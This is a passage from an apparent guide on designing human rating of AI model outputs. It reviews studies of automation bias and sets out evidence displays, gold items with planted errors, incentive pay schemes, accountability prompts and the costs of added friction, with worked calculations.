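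In the fact-checking experiment, raters could check the sentence against the quoted evidence. A rater who doubts that strawberries contain much vitamin C can compare 58.8 mg with the 40 mg an adult needs, whatever the assistant concluded. This may be why evidence improved accuracy when hints did not, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Time spent on the advice did not explain the results. Bo and colleagues measured how long people spent on the advice relative to the original question. The disclaimer took about as long as plain advice and had the best result on the LSAT. Highlighting took significantly longer than plain advice. Hints, which nearly doubled the relative time on the jars, mostly led people to stop using the advice.

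Participants also judged their own decisions poorly. On the LSAT, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. All three changes made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

### Partial explanations and the difficulty of the task

A partial explanation gives people part of the AI's reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. Sander de Jong, Ville Paananen, Benjamin Tag and Niels van Berkel studied this in 2025 as a way to reduce over-acceptance. De Jong later reported that participants engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to reason through the task alone, and relied on the AI's suggestions when they didn't. As in the meal experiment, the effect also varied with Need for Cognition.

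This is a problem for routing, because the items a model is unsure about are often hard for people too. Raters who feel lost may substitute whatever they can see for the missing verdict. If the display contains an argument for one label, they can infer the label and accept it. Leaving out part of the argument then makes it harder to check without making it less persuasive.

The effort-saving account explains why a fuller explanation can sometimes do better than a partial one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce over-acceptance in some studies because they did not make the AI's answer easy enough to check. Removing steps from an explanation makes checking even harder. In a maze, a complete path lets someone see whether the route hits a wall, but half a path leaves them to solve the rest. For a factual claim, however, a complete explanation may just be a longer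 argument for the wrong answer, and a short quote could be easier to check.

The three tasks in these experiments differ in the evidence available to the rater. Fact-checkers need information from outside the page, and an assistant can fetch it for them. An LSAT question already contains everything needed to answer it, so the assistant can add only an argument, not evidence. The jar photographs hide many of the beans, so raters can't find the exact number by checking. Before hiding a verdict, a designer should ask what else the rater could use to reach the answer. If there is nothing, hiding the verdict will mostly add work.

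### Building an evidence display

Raters have to be able to trust that a quote is real. The assistant in the fact-checking experiment could only quote text that appeared word for word in its search results, and a program checked this. Without such a check, a language model may invent a quotation, and a rater who sees no verdict may be even less suspicious of it than one who sees a verdict. Each quote also needs a link to its source, because a couple of sentences can mean something different in context.

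The choice of quotes can reveal the verdict. The assistant had to cite every selected quote in its reasoning, so raters saw the passages that had led it to its conclusion. A designer can test how much the evidence reveals by showing it to a few people without the original item and asking them to guess the model's verdict. If they nearly always guess correctly, leaving out the verdict does little to hide it.

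To address Miller's objection, the assistant could search separately for reasons to choose each label and show the best quotes from each search. Raters would see both sides without the long arguments they may have ignored in the debate display. None of the experiments above tested this, and it could make a well-established fact look disputed if one side's quotes come from poor sources.

Evidence takes other forms in other tasks. For a claimed fault in code, it could be an input that makes the program fail, which the rater can run. For a summary, it could be the passage in the original document that each sentence came from. These displays would have to pass the same test as the quotes, with errors planted in both the evidence and the hidden verdict.

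A project that works with the same raters for months should keep a small unassisted group throughout and compare it with the assisted raters on the same items. If the unassisted group catches up, the designer can remove the evidence and save time. If the unassisted group overtakes the assisted raters, the display has started to do harm, as the full report did in the later wave.

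## Using gold items and pay to reward catching errors

A good display makes checking easier, but raters may still skip the check if they earn the same for accepting a wrong verdict as for catching it. Designers can use gold items, which have known answers, to see which raters catch errors, and can base pay and future work on the results.

### How gold items work

To build a set of gold items, the designer has experts label real items separately, without seeing the model's output, and keeps the items on which they agree. A few unassisted raters then label these items. If most of them disagree with the experts on an item, the experts' answer may be wrong or the instructions unclear, and the designer should drop it.

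Software places the gold items at random positions in each batch. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes gold items as common on crowdsourcing platforms and notes that using more of them makes a rater's bonus depend less on luck but requires the designer to have more known answers.

The interface can show raters whether they got a gold item right, either immediately or at the end of the batch. The designer can also pay bonuses for doing well on gold items and stop giving work to raters who fail too many. Removing those raters raises the average accuracy of the rest even if nobody has become more careful, so a comparison between two interfaces should include everyone who started.

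### Why ordinary gold misses over-acceptance

Suppose a model's suggestions are right 95% of the time and the designer draws 20 gold items at random. A rater who accepts every suggestion without reading has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on them (0.95²⁰) and a 38% chance of making exactly one (20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹), which adds up to a 74% chance of making at most one.

A rater who ignores the suggestions and is right on 90% of items has only a 39% chance of making at most one mistake. Removing everyone with two or more mistakes would therefore usually keep the rater who never reads and lose the one who does. Schroeder and colleagues' understanding checks may have had a similar weakness, since raters failed them about equally often with and without suggestions.

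Gold items with planted errors detect over-acceptance because a rater who accepts every suggestion fails all of them. The set also needs gold items with correct suggestions, scored separately, because raters could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

### Making planted errors realistic

The designer can start with the mistakes found while measuring the model's accuracy, along with the reasoning, quotes and confidence score that a rater would see. If there are too few, the designer can ask the same model to argue for a wrong label several times and keep the most convincing attempt. Jain and colleagues used a similar method to produce the two sides of their debates. Errors made this way may be more persuasive than the model's usual ones, so raters could accept them more often.

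Raters can learn to recognise planted errors if the same item comes up twice, if they share answers in a forum, or if the planted suggestions differ from the rest in length or tone. The designer can reduce these clues by using the same model and format for planted and ordinary suggestions and by retiring items after limited use.

A later audit can show whether raters have learned to recognise planted errors as tests. Suppose they accept 20% of planted errors but 50% of the model's own errors that the audit finds. Either the planted errors are too easy to catch or raters recognise them as tests. In both cases, the gold results overstate how well raters catch the model's own errors.

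The designer also has to replace raters' answers to planted-error items with the known correct ones before using the labels. Otherwise the test would add mistakes to the dataset.

### How many errors to plant

A few planted errors are enough to identify raters who accept nearly everything. The table compares two hypothetical raters, a careful one who accepts 30% of planted errors and another who accepts 90%.

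| Planted errors seen | Number accepted that leads to removal | Chance of removing the careful rater | Chance of removing the other rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 4 or more | 3.1% | 92% |
| 10 | 7 or more | 1.1% | 99% |

Real raters may accept far more than 30% without being careless, so the designer should set the limit after seeing how often unassisted raters make the same mistakes.

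Raters who see too many planted errors can learn to distrust a good model. If there are two possible labels and the model is right 95% of the time, the odds that its verdict is correct are 19 to 1. A rater whose own reading favours the other label by 4 to 1 should still accept that verdict. But if a fifth of the batch is planted errors, the suggestions on screen are right only 76% of the time, or odds of about 3.2 to 1. A rater who judges the model by those suggestions would reject the same verdict.

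If 5% of the batch were planted errors, the suggestions would be right about 90% of the time, and the rater should still accept them. Even this small share nearly doubles the number of wrong suggestions that raters see. Telling raters afterwards which suggestions were tests might protect their trust in the model, but those gold items can't then be reused.

### Paying for caught errors

Raters can't tell which items contain planted errors, so to earn a bonus for catching them they have to check every item. The bonus therefore has to cover the time they spend on checks that find nothing.

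Suppose a check takes two minutes and the rater could otherwise earn $12 an hour, so each check costs $0.40 in time. If 5% of items contain a planted error and a check reveals it 80% of the time, the average return from checking an item is 0.05 × 0.80 × the bonus, so the bonus must be at least $10 per caught error to cover the rater's time. That averages $0.40 per item checked, and raters who never check earn none of it. Halving the time a check takes would halve the bonus needed. The risk of losing future work also gives raters a reason to check, so the bonus could be smaller.

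A payment for every rejected error would also reward raters who reject everything. With a $10 bonus per error, they would earn an average of $0.50 per item without reading the items. The designer can prevent this by paying the bonus only to raters who also accept most of the correct suggestions among their gold items.

### Paying for honest confidence

Calibration pay rewards raters for stating how sure they are, so that doubtful labels can go to someone else for review. One method uses a quadratic score, a version of which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

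score = 1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the rater's stated confidence in their answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the rater truly believes the chance of being right is q, the expected score is:

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)(1 − r²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on what the rater reports. It is zero when r equals q and lowers the score otherwise, so the expected score is highest when the rater reports their true belief.

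If a gold item pays $1 times the score, a rater who is really 70% sure faces these payments:

| Stated confidence | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Reporting true confidence earns the most, but only slightly. Claiming 90% costs this rater only 4 cents on average, which many people would not notice. Someone who picks one of two labels at random and always claims 50% confidence earns $0.75 without reading anything.

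The score also does little to discourage over-acceptance if the gold items are a random sample. With a model that is right 95% of the time, a rater can accept every verdict without checking it, state 95% confidence and earn about $0.95 per item. Perfect checking would earn $1, so checking adds less than 5 cents per item.

Planting errors in half the gold items would cut the payment for accepting outputs unread to about $0.55. But raters who worked out that half the gold items were wrong could earn $0.75 by stating 50% confidence on everything, although the model is right on 95% of ordinary items. Their confidence scores would then be useless for deciding which ordinary labels need review. One solution is to base calibration pay on randomly drawn gold items and pay a separate bonus for catching planted errors.

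### The "Double or Nothing" rule

Shah and Zhou let raters skip items they are unsure about. In their example, the bonus starts at 10 cents and depends on three gold items. Each right answer doubles it, an "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. The largest possible bonus is 80 cents.

The general rule uses a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which the designer wants an answer (50% in the example). A right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, so a rater who believes an answer has probability q of being right expects it to multiply the bonus by q/T. This is above 1 only if q is above T, so the rater should answer in that case and skip otherwise.

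Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that both rewards honest skipping and satisfies a condition they call "no free lunch". The condition requires the minimum payment when every gold answer a rater attempts is wrong. The proof starts from the fact that a rater whose confidence is exactly T must expect the same payment from answering or skipping:

T × payment if right + (1 − T) × payment if wrong = payment if skipped

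If the minimum payment is zero, a rater who gets one item wrong and skips the rest earns nothing. If this rater answers another item instead of skipping it, the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Payments can't be negative, so the payment must be zero whether the new answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step shows that any wrong answer reduces the bonus to zero, however many others are right. If no answers are wrong, the equation implies that replacing a skip with a right answer multiplies the payment by 1/T, which gives the multiplication rule.

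An additive rule can also reward honest skipping, but it pays more to people who make no effort. With three gold items, two labels and a maximum of 80 cents, someone who guesses at random would average 40 cents under the additive rule that Shah and Zhou describe and 10 cents under the rule they propose. Adding more gold items would lower the 10-cent average but not the 40-cent one.

For ratings with two labels, T has to be above 50%, because raters always believe their preferred label has at least an even chance of being right. With T at 75%, the bonus would start at about 34 cents and grow by a third with each right answer.

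Like the quadratic score, this rule assumes that gold items are a random sample of the work. With a random sample, someone who accepts every verdict from a model that is right 95% of the time would average about 69 of the 80 cents. If one of the three gold items were a planted error, that rater would get nothing. But a careful rater who misses 30% of planted errors would also get nothing nearly a third of the time, so the rule may be too harsh for items with subtle mistakes.

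### Bonuses and accuracy

Shah and Zhou tested their rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, including image, text and speech recognition. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the new rule, and 35 used a version with several confidence levels. That makes 945 completed tasks, although some people may have done more than one.

Workers who could skip items made far fewer mistakes on the ones they answered, at a similar or lower total cost in most tasks. Some of that improvement came from skipping the hard items. For a fairer comparison, the researchers combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. The error rate was still lower with skipping in most cases, often by half or more.

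The comparison group also earned money for correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how accuracy bonuses compare with flat pay. The skip button and the payment rule changed together, so the button alone may account for some of the gain. Workers saw no AI suggestions. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that moderate changes to the payment amounts would have affected the results, because workers had little time to understand the rule.

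More direct evidence comes from the maze experiments of Vasconcelos et al., in which higher pay for correct answers reduced over-acceptance. No trial seems to have tested whether planted-error items, with or without a bonus, reduce over-acceptance among people rating language-model output. Akbulut et al. and Ghosh et al. planted errors to measure over-acceptance rather than to reduce it.

### A reward and feedback experiment

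Rewarding people for working without the AI is different from rewarding accuracy. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from August 2026 that tested the first kind of reward. The 704 participants, recruited in the UK through Prolific, did a learning task rather than a rating task. They practised fraction arithmetic and then took a six-question test alone. The researchers measured how often participants asked a language model for the complete answer, which the paper calls answer offloading.

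One group had no AI. The others could ask an assistant built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for guidance, an intermediate result or the full solution. The experiment tested two interventions, separately and together:

- **Reward:** a correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 after an intermediate result and 1 after the complete answer. The points had no cash value.
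- **Metacognitive feedback:** after each exercise, a message described how the participant had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. It also suggested something to notice about their own understanding.

| Group | Exercises where participants requested the complete answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
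| Assistant with reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would request the complete answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 50%. The reward had no significant effect on either. The tests for feedback were one-sided, and their 95% confidence intervals extended to, or slightly past, no effect. The interval for the reward's effect on requests for the complete answer also included a halving of the odds, so the experiment does not establish that feedback works better than a reward.

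The share of participants who asked for at least one complete answer was about the same with feedback (38%) as with the assistant alone (39%). The main difference seems to have been in how often they kept offloading. Participants who had offloaded one exercise also offloaded the next 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. A similar message for raters might read, "You accepted the last 12 verdicts without opening a source." It would require no gold items, but nobody in this experiment was checking for errors, so its effect on over-acceptance is unknown.

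The reward made people less likely to use the assistant at all. In a rating task, raters could end up ignoring correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. A designer who wants accurate labels should reward accuracy and leave raters free to use the model when it helps.

### Feedback on mistakes

Maier and colleagues added feedback about how people used the assistant. With gold items, raters learn which answers they got wrong. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested "visible gold", gold items that workers can see and learn from, on a task of drawing boxes around objects in images. The best versions improved accuracy by 7% over the baseline. This is encouraging for gold feedback in general, but drawing boxes is very different from deciding whether to trust a model's verdict.

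Feedback on a planted error should explain the mistake. A rater who sees only "Incorrect" learns just that the suggestion was wrong, and the easiest lesson to draw is to trust the model less. Pointing out the sentence that contradicts the model's verdict shows the rater how to find similar errors.

### Experience of the system's failures

Raters may also become more careful after seeing the system fail, even without a bonus. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. The researchers warned all the students to cross-check every diagnosis.

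For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Every student then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Of the students who had not seen an earlier error, 20.4% accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had.

These percentages represent only 9 of 44 people in one group and 2 of 44 in the other. The paper reports a significant difference, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.05. Among the students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses, 3 of the 22 who hadn't seen the early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 22 who had. The benefit may fade over a long run of correct suggestions, and a long rating batch could contain several hundred of them, but these groups are too small to tell whether it does.

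Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information needed to reject it, but four of the five seemed not to have taken it in. Such raters would appear careful if an interface recorded whether they opened a source, but a planted error would show that they had missed the problem.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation tested whether experience of one type of failure protects against another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students and later excluded one. Half the students faced ten faults during training, and the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of them. The other half were only told that failures were possible.

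When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The warned group seems to have learned nearly as much from one failure during the session as the other group had from training.

But the training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. About 74% of them accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, with nearly equal proportions in each group. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier study with the opposite training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the alarm was silent.

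In a rating task, a missed alarm corresponds to a fault that the model leaves off its list, and a wrong diagnosis to an incorrect verdict. These results suggest that training should include examples of both and explain how to catch each one. Training examples are also easier to manage than errors planted in live work, because raters know they are practising and their answers never enter the dataset.

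Training alone is unlikely to be enough. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias occurs in both experts and beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In the spacecraft results, experience reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, which does not contradict the review.

### Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Airport security has long used a practice similar to planted-error items. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes X-ray machines that show screeners artificial but realistic threats during routine work. The machine displays a message when a screener finds a projected threat, misses one by not responding within a set time, or raises an alarm when none was projected. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain that many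 airports use the results to measure how well screeners detect threats.

Security screeners rarely see real threats, and people are more likely to miss something they rarely encounter. Screeners would also get little feedback from normal work alone. Raters who review a very accurate model have the same two problems, and gold items mixed into ordinary batches could help with both.

Studies of the airport projection data also suggest combining results before drawing conclusions about a particular screener, and the same applies to raters. If a rater accepts five of ten planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way, so ranking raters by a week's results would mostly measure luck.

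Other parts of the practice are harder to copy. An airport can place a stored picture of a weapon in images of many different bags, but a wrong suggestion usually has to fit the particular item being rated. Success at screening also doesn't guarantee success at rating, because screeners have to notice an object, while raters have to reject a claim that comes with an explanation.

The harm from false alarms also differs between baggage screening and rating. People miss rare threats partly because they become less willing to report them, and showing threats more often can restore that willingness without making anyone better at recognising threats. Finding more weapons may justify some unnecessary bag searches. In a rating project, the same shift would make raters reject more correct suggestions, and a model that is right 95% of the time may well be above the break-even accuracy.

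## Telling raters they will have to justify their ratings

An accountability prompt tells raters that they will have to justify their judgments or put their names to them. It is easy to add to the instructions and can cover every item in a batch, whereas gold items test raters only on questions whose answers the designer already knows. Experiments have produced mixed results, partly because accountability can motivate people to please a reviewer instead of checking the facts.

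### Forms of accountability

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* uses a definition from public administration, in which people are accountable if they have to explain and justify their conduct to others who can question them, judge them and possibly impose consequences. A rating project can do this in several ways:

- **Later interview:** before starting, raters learn that someone will ask them about some of their ratings.
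- **Written reason:** raters type a short justification for each label.
- **Named label:** the rater's name appears beside the label, where colleagues or reviewers can see it.
- **Random audit:** a reviewer checks a random selection of ratings.

By this definition, attaching a rater's name to a label creates little accountability unless someone reads the label and can ask the rater about it. Designers can also combine forms of accountability. In *The social context of accountability*, for example, people rating job performance expected a supervisor to review their written justifications.

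### When accountability makes people think harder

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research on accountability. According to the summary in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), accountability usually helped most when people learned about it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

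People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it, and people who have already committed to a position can look for arguments to defend it. People who can do neither have to anticipate objections by looking for weaknesses in their own reasoning. Accepting the fact-checking assistant's label for the bridge sentence seems safe to a rater who believes the reviewer trusts the assistant, but a rater who can't guess the reviewer's opinion has more reason to check whether the quoted page is about the right bridge.

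Wilkins reports that in one of Tetlock's early experiments, people who were held accountable gave less weight to the first information they received, which is relevant to anchoring. But participants in these early experiments were judging other people, and Wilkins cautions that the findings may not apply to work with automated systems.

Designers also have to decide whether raters should explain how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for the result (outcome accountability). *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference in performance between the two. Performance was 0.96 standard deviations higher under process accountability in the three experiments with simple tasks, and 0.48 higher under outcome accountability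 in the six with complex tasks.

This is weak support for choosing between outcome and process accountability by task. Results varied greatly even among tasks of similar complexity. For one of the three simple-task experiments, the paper lists 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability. The analysis also compares the two only with each other, so it can't show whether either is better than no accountability.

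Process questions have a practical advantage for rating work, because a reviewer can ask what a rater checked even if nobody yet knows the right answer. They may also make people less self-serving. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes a simulated investment study in which people who expected to explain their decision process made fewer choices that benefited themselves at a client's expense, while those who expected to explain the outcome made more.

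### The flight simulations

The best-known experiments on accountability and automated advice used simulated flights. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes the task in a related experiment with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

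The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong directions for another 6. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong directions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The aid still improved their total score from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67.

These participants underestimated the aid, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when its true accuracy was 94%. Telling raters that a model is imperfect may therefore do little if they still see no reason to check each verdict.

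In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the system more and decided better. According to Wilkins, accountability made people less likely both to follow wrong advice and to miss what the aid did not flag. Both effective instructions concerned the quality of the work, so a project that holds raters accountable for their speed should not expect the same result.

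In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, which depended instead on how accountable they felt. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

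Pilots may already feel accountable for safety, so a prompt might add little. The result may also reflect personality, since a conscientious person is likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments. The 1998 study found the link only by looking back through its data, so it doesn't show that making someone feel accountable will make them check.

Adding a second person does not seem to solve the problem either. Kupfer and colleagues describe another flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants who learned about the bias and were encouraged to check the system did better than those who were only prompted to check it.

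### A hiring experiment with AI recommendations

Kupfer and colleagues tested an accountability prompt with an AI system that recommended job applicants. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that showed the AI's suitability rating for each applicant. The researchers planted three errors per job. The AI overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it had not recognised. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

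Everyone received basic instructions, and two groups received something more:

- **Responsibility:** participants read that data protection law obliged them to verify the AI's assessment, that the decision was their responsibility, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.
- **Error warning:** participants read how the AI produced its scores, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all relevant information before deciding.

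The error warning made people check more, but the responsibility message did not. People who spent longer on the detailed profiles chose more of the suitable applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly, but that is not evidence that they were better.

The responsibility message changed what participants said about why they checked the AI. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.50 for the statement that they had checked it because they felt responsible, compared with 2.64 in the control group. A designer who relied on these answers alone would have concluded that the message worked, but records of participants' clicks, page visits and time showed no corresponding increase in checking.

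The experiment had about 31 people per instruction group. A comparison of two groups that size has only about a 35% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the effect the researchers had planned for, so the responsibility message could have had a moderate benefit that they missed. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the warning about errors, because the group that received it also learned how the AI worked.

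*Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that warnings reduced the biases people picked up from an AI. Together these results suggest that an accountability prompt should at least explain what could be wrong with the model's output.

### Remote raters and unreliable aids

Raters often work at home and never meet the person who reviews their work. Wilkins tested accountability under similar conditions, with no authority figure present. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting their data.

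The groups differed significantly on 3 of 11 measures: the number of resources shared, the player's score and the automated partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Accountability may therefore work at a distance, but the game did not test whether people catch wrong advice. The groups also differed in more than the promise of an interview, since believing that nobody is recording the game could itself make people less careful.

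*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* comes closer to a rating task. Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountable students may have accepted less bad advice from the less reliable aid, or they may have rejected more good advice from the better one.

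### Is it safer to agree with the model?

An accountability prompt could increase over-acceptance if raters think that agreeing with the model is easier to defend. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Hall (2015) reports that accountability has reduced some biases and amplified others, and that studies have linked it to flawed performance evaluations. None of this research tested deference to a language model, but a rater whose employer promotes the model could easily conclude that the employer wants agreement.

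An audit can make over-acceptance worse if raters have to explain only their disagreements with the model. If a rater judges 500 items, disagrees with the model on 100, and has to explain half of those disagreements, the rater can avoid all 50 explanations by accepting every verdict. Asking about a random 10% of all 500 items would also produce 50 explanations, but agreeing would no longer reduce the rater's chance of being asked. The project can still send disagreements to a second rater to settle the label, as long as the first rater doesn't have to defend each one.

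Raters may instead decide that being caught accepting a mistake is the worst outcome, and reject too many outputs. Reviewers should therefore question wrong rejections as seriously as wrong acceptances. They should also accept a reasonable explanation for a wrong answer, since a rater can check a source properly and still be misled by it.

### Reasons written after the decision

A written reason does not prove that the rater reasoned before choosing. A rater who has already accepted a verdict can look for a sentence that supports it, or paraphrase the assistant's own explanation if it is on the screen. Raters could also have an outside chatbot write the reason. The text may read well in all these cases, so a reviewer can learn little from its quality about whether anyone checked the item.

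In an answer-first interface, asking raters to justify their locked first answer gives them a position to defend when the verdict appears. Tetlock's warning about justifying past statements suggests asking for a reason only with the final answer. The form could also ask for the reason before the label buttons become active, although the experiments above did not test this order.

A pointer to evidence is easier to check than a paragraph of prose. For the bridge sentence, the rater could select the passage that gives the opening date and the words that identify the bridge. A chatbot could still find these, but a reviewer can quickly see whether they are right. In an interview, the reviewer can show the item again and ask about a detail that the assistant did not mention. The interview should take place soon after the batch, before an honest rater has forgotten the item.

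### Weak and stronger prompts

A weak prompt might read:

> "You are responsible for the accuracy of your ratings. Please check the assistant's output carefully. Your work may be reviewed."

It resembles the responsibility message that failed to increase checking in the hiring experiment, and it is vaguer about what will happen later. A stronger version for a fact-checking project would be:

> "The assistant is sometimes wrong. For example, it may quote a page about a different place with the same name, so check that the source matches the claim. After this batch, a reviewer will ask you about five ratings chosen at random, whether or not you agreed with the assistant. The reviewer will not have seen the assistant's verdicts. Be ready to explain what you checked and how it led to your answer. You can agree with the assistant if the evidence supports it."

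The evidence supports some parts of this wording better than others.

| Feature | Support |
|---|---|
| Describes a possible error and how to check for it | The error warning increased checking in the hiring experiment, though it did not give an example this specific |
| Appears before the first rating | Lerner and Tetlock's review, mostly from studies without AI |
| Reviewer's opinion is unknown | The same review |
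| Asks how the rater decided | Mixed experiments, plus a correlation among pilots and students |
| Selects ratings regardless of agreement | Untested, but removes a reason to defer |

If the prompt tells raters they will have to justify their ratings, that has to be true. Kupfer and colleagues told participants at the end that they would not have to justify their decisions after all, but regular raters would soon learn to ignore the prompt if the interviews never happened. Holding interviews, however, makes it hard to keep the audience unknown, because raters gradually learn what a particular reviewer wants. Wilkins points out that people at work usually know whom they answer to. Rotating reviewers might help.

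Reminding raters that they will have to justify their ratings may also help. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, researchers told participants at the outset that they would have to share their impressions of other people, then reminded them just before they made and justified their judgments. The experiment did not involve AI, but its procedure is easy to copy in a rating interface.

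A designer should test the stronger prompt against the error warning alone, because the stronger prompt combines several changes. If both groups catch the same number of planted errors, the interviews add work without improving the labels. The test should run over several batches, since Wilkins notes that most accountability experiments were short and that nobody knows how long the effects last.

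## What friction costs and how raters get around it

Forced waits, first answers and audit interviews all take up raters' time. They can also make raters reject correct suggestions, and some raters will look for ways around these steps. A designer should estimate these effects before adding a step, because the same money might improve accuracy more elsewhere.

### The cost of preventing one error

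In the invented example used earlier to explain break-even accuracy, the model was right 80% of the time and a required check raised accuracy on wrong-suggestion items by 18 points. Suppose the check adds 20 seconds to each item and raters earn $20 an hour, so the extra time costs $0.11 an item. Then:

cost per prevented error = $0.111 / (0.20 × 0.18) = $3.09

The cost per prevented error rises as the model improves, because raters spend more of the extra time on suggestions that were already right. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same check would cost $12.35 per prevented error.

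These figures leave out the correct suggestions that raters now reject. Over 1,000 items, the check costs $111 and prevents 36 accepted errors. But it also lowers accuracy by 6 points on items where the suggestion is correct, which adds 48 wrong rejections and leaves the dataset with 12 more mistakes overall.

That can still be a good purchase if an accepted error costs k times as much as a wrong rejection and k is large enough. In the symbols of the break-even formula, the cost becomes:

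extra cost per item / [(1 − p)kG − pL]

With k = 3, the project pays about $1.85 to avoid as much harm as one wrong rejection causes. If the denominator is zero or negative, the check isn't worth having even if it is free.

The 20-second figure should come from a pilot, since the delay is hard to guess. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, answering before seeing the model's output added a step but did not measurably slow the radiologists.

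### Buying a second opinion instead

The designer could spend the money on more raters. Suppose a second rater judges the item without seeing the model's output or the first rater's answer. If the two raters disagree, a third does the same, and the majority answer becomes the label. Each of these ratings takes a minute and costs $0.33. Unassisted raters are right on 55% of the items the model gets wrong and 80% of those it gets right.

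The table compares this with the check. It also shows the results of using either one only on the 250 items where the model is least confident, assuming the model is right on 60% of those and the other rates stay the same.

| Purchase, per 1,000 items | Extra cost | Accepted errors prevented | Change in wrong rejections | Change in total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on every item | $111 | 36 | +48 | +12 |
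| Check on 250 uncertain items | $28 | 18 | +9 | −9 |
| Second opinions on every item | $434 | 30 | −12 | −42 |
| Second opinions on 250 uncertain items | $113 | 15 | −2 | −17 |

Checking every item adds 12 mistakes, while buying second opinions on only the uncertain items removes 17 for almost the same cost. Checking only the uncertain items is the cheapest way to remove mistakes, at about $3 each. Second opinions on those items cost about $6.55 per mistake removed but remove nearly twice as many.

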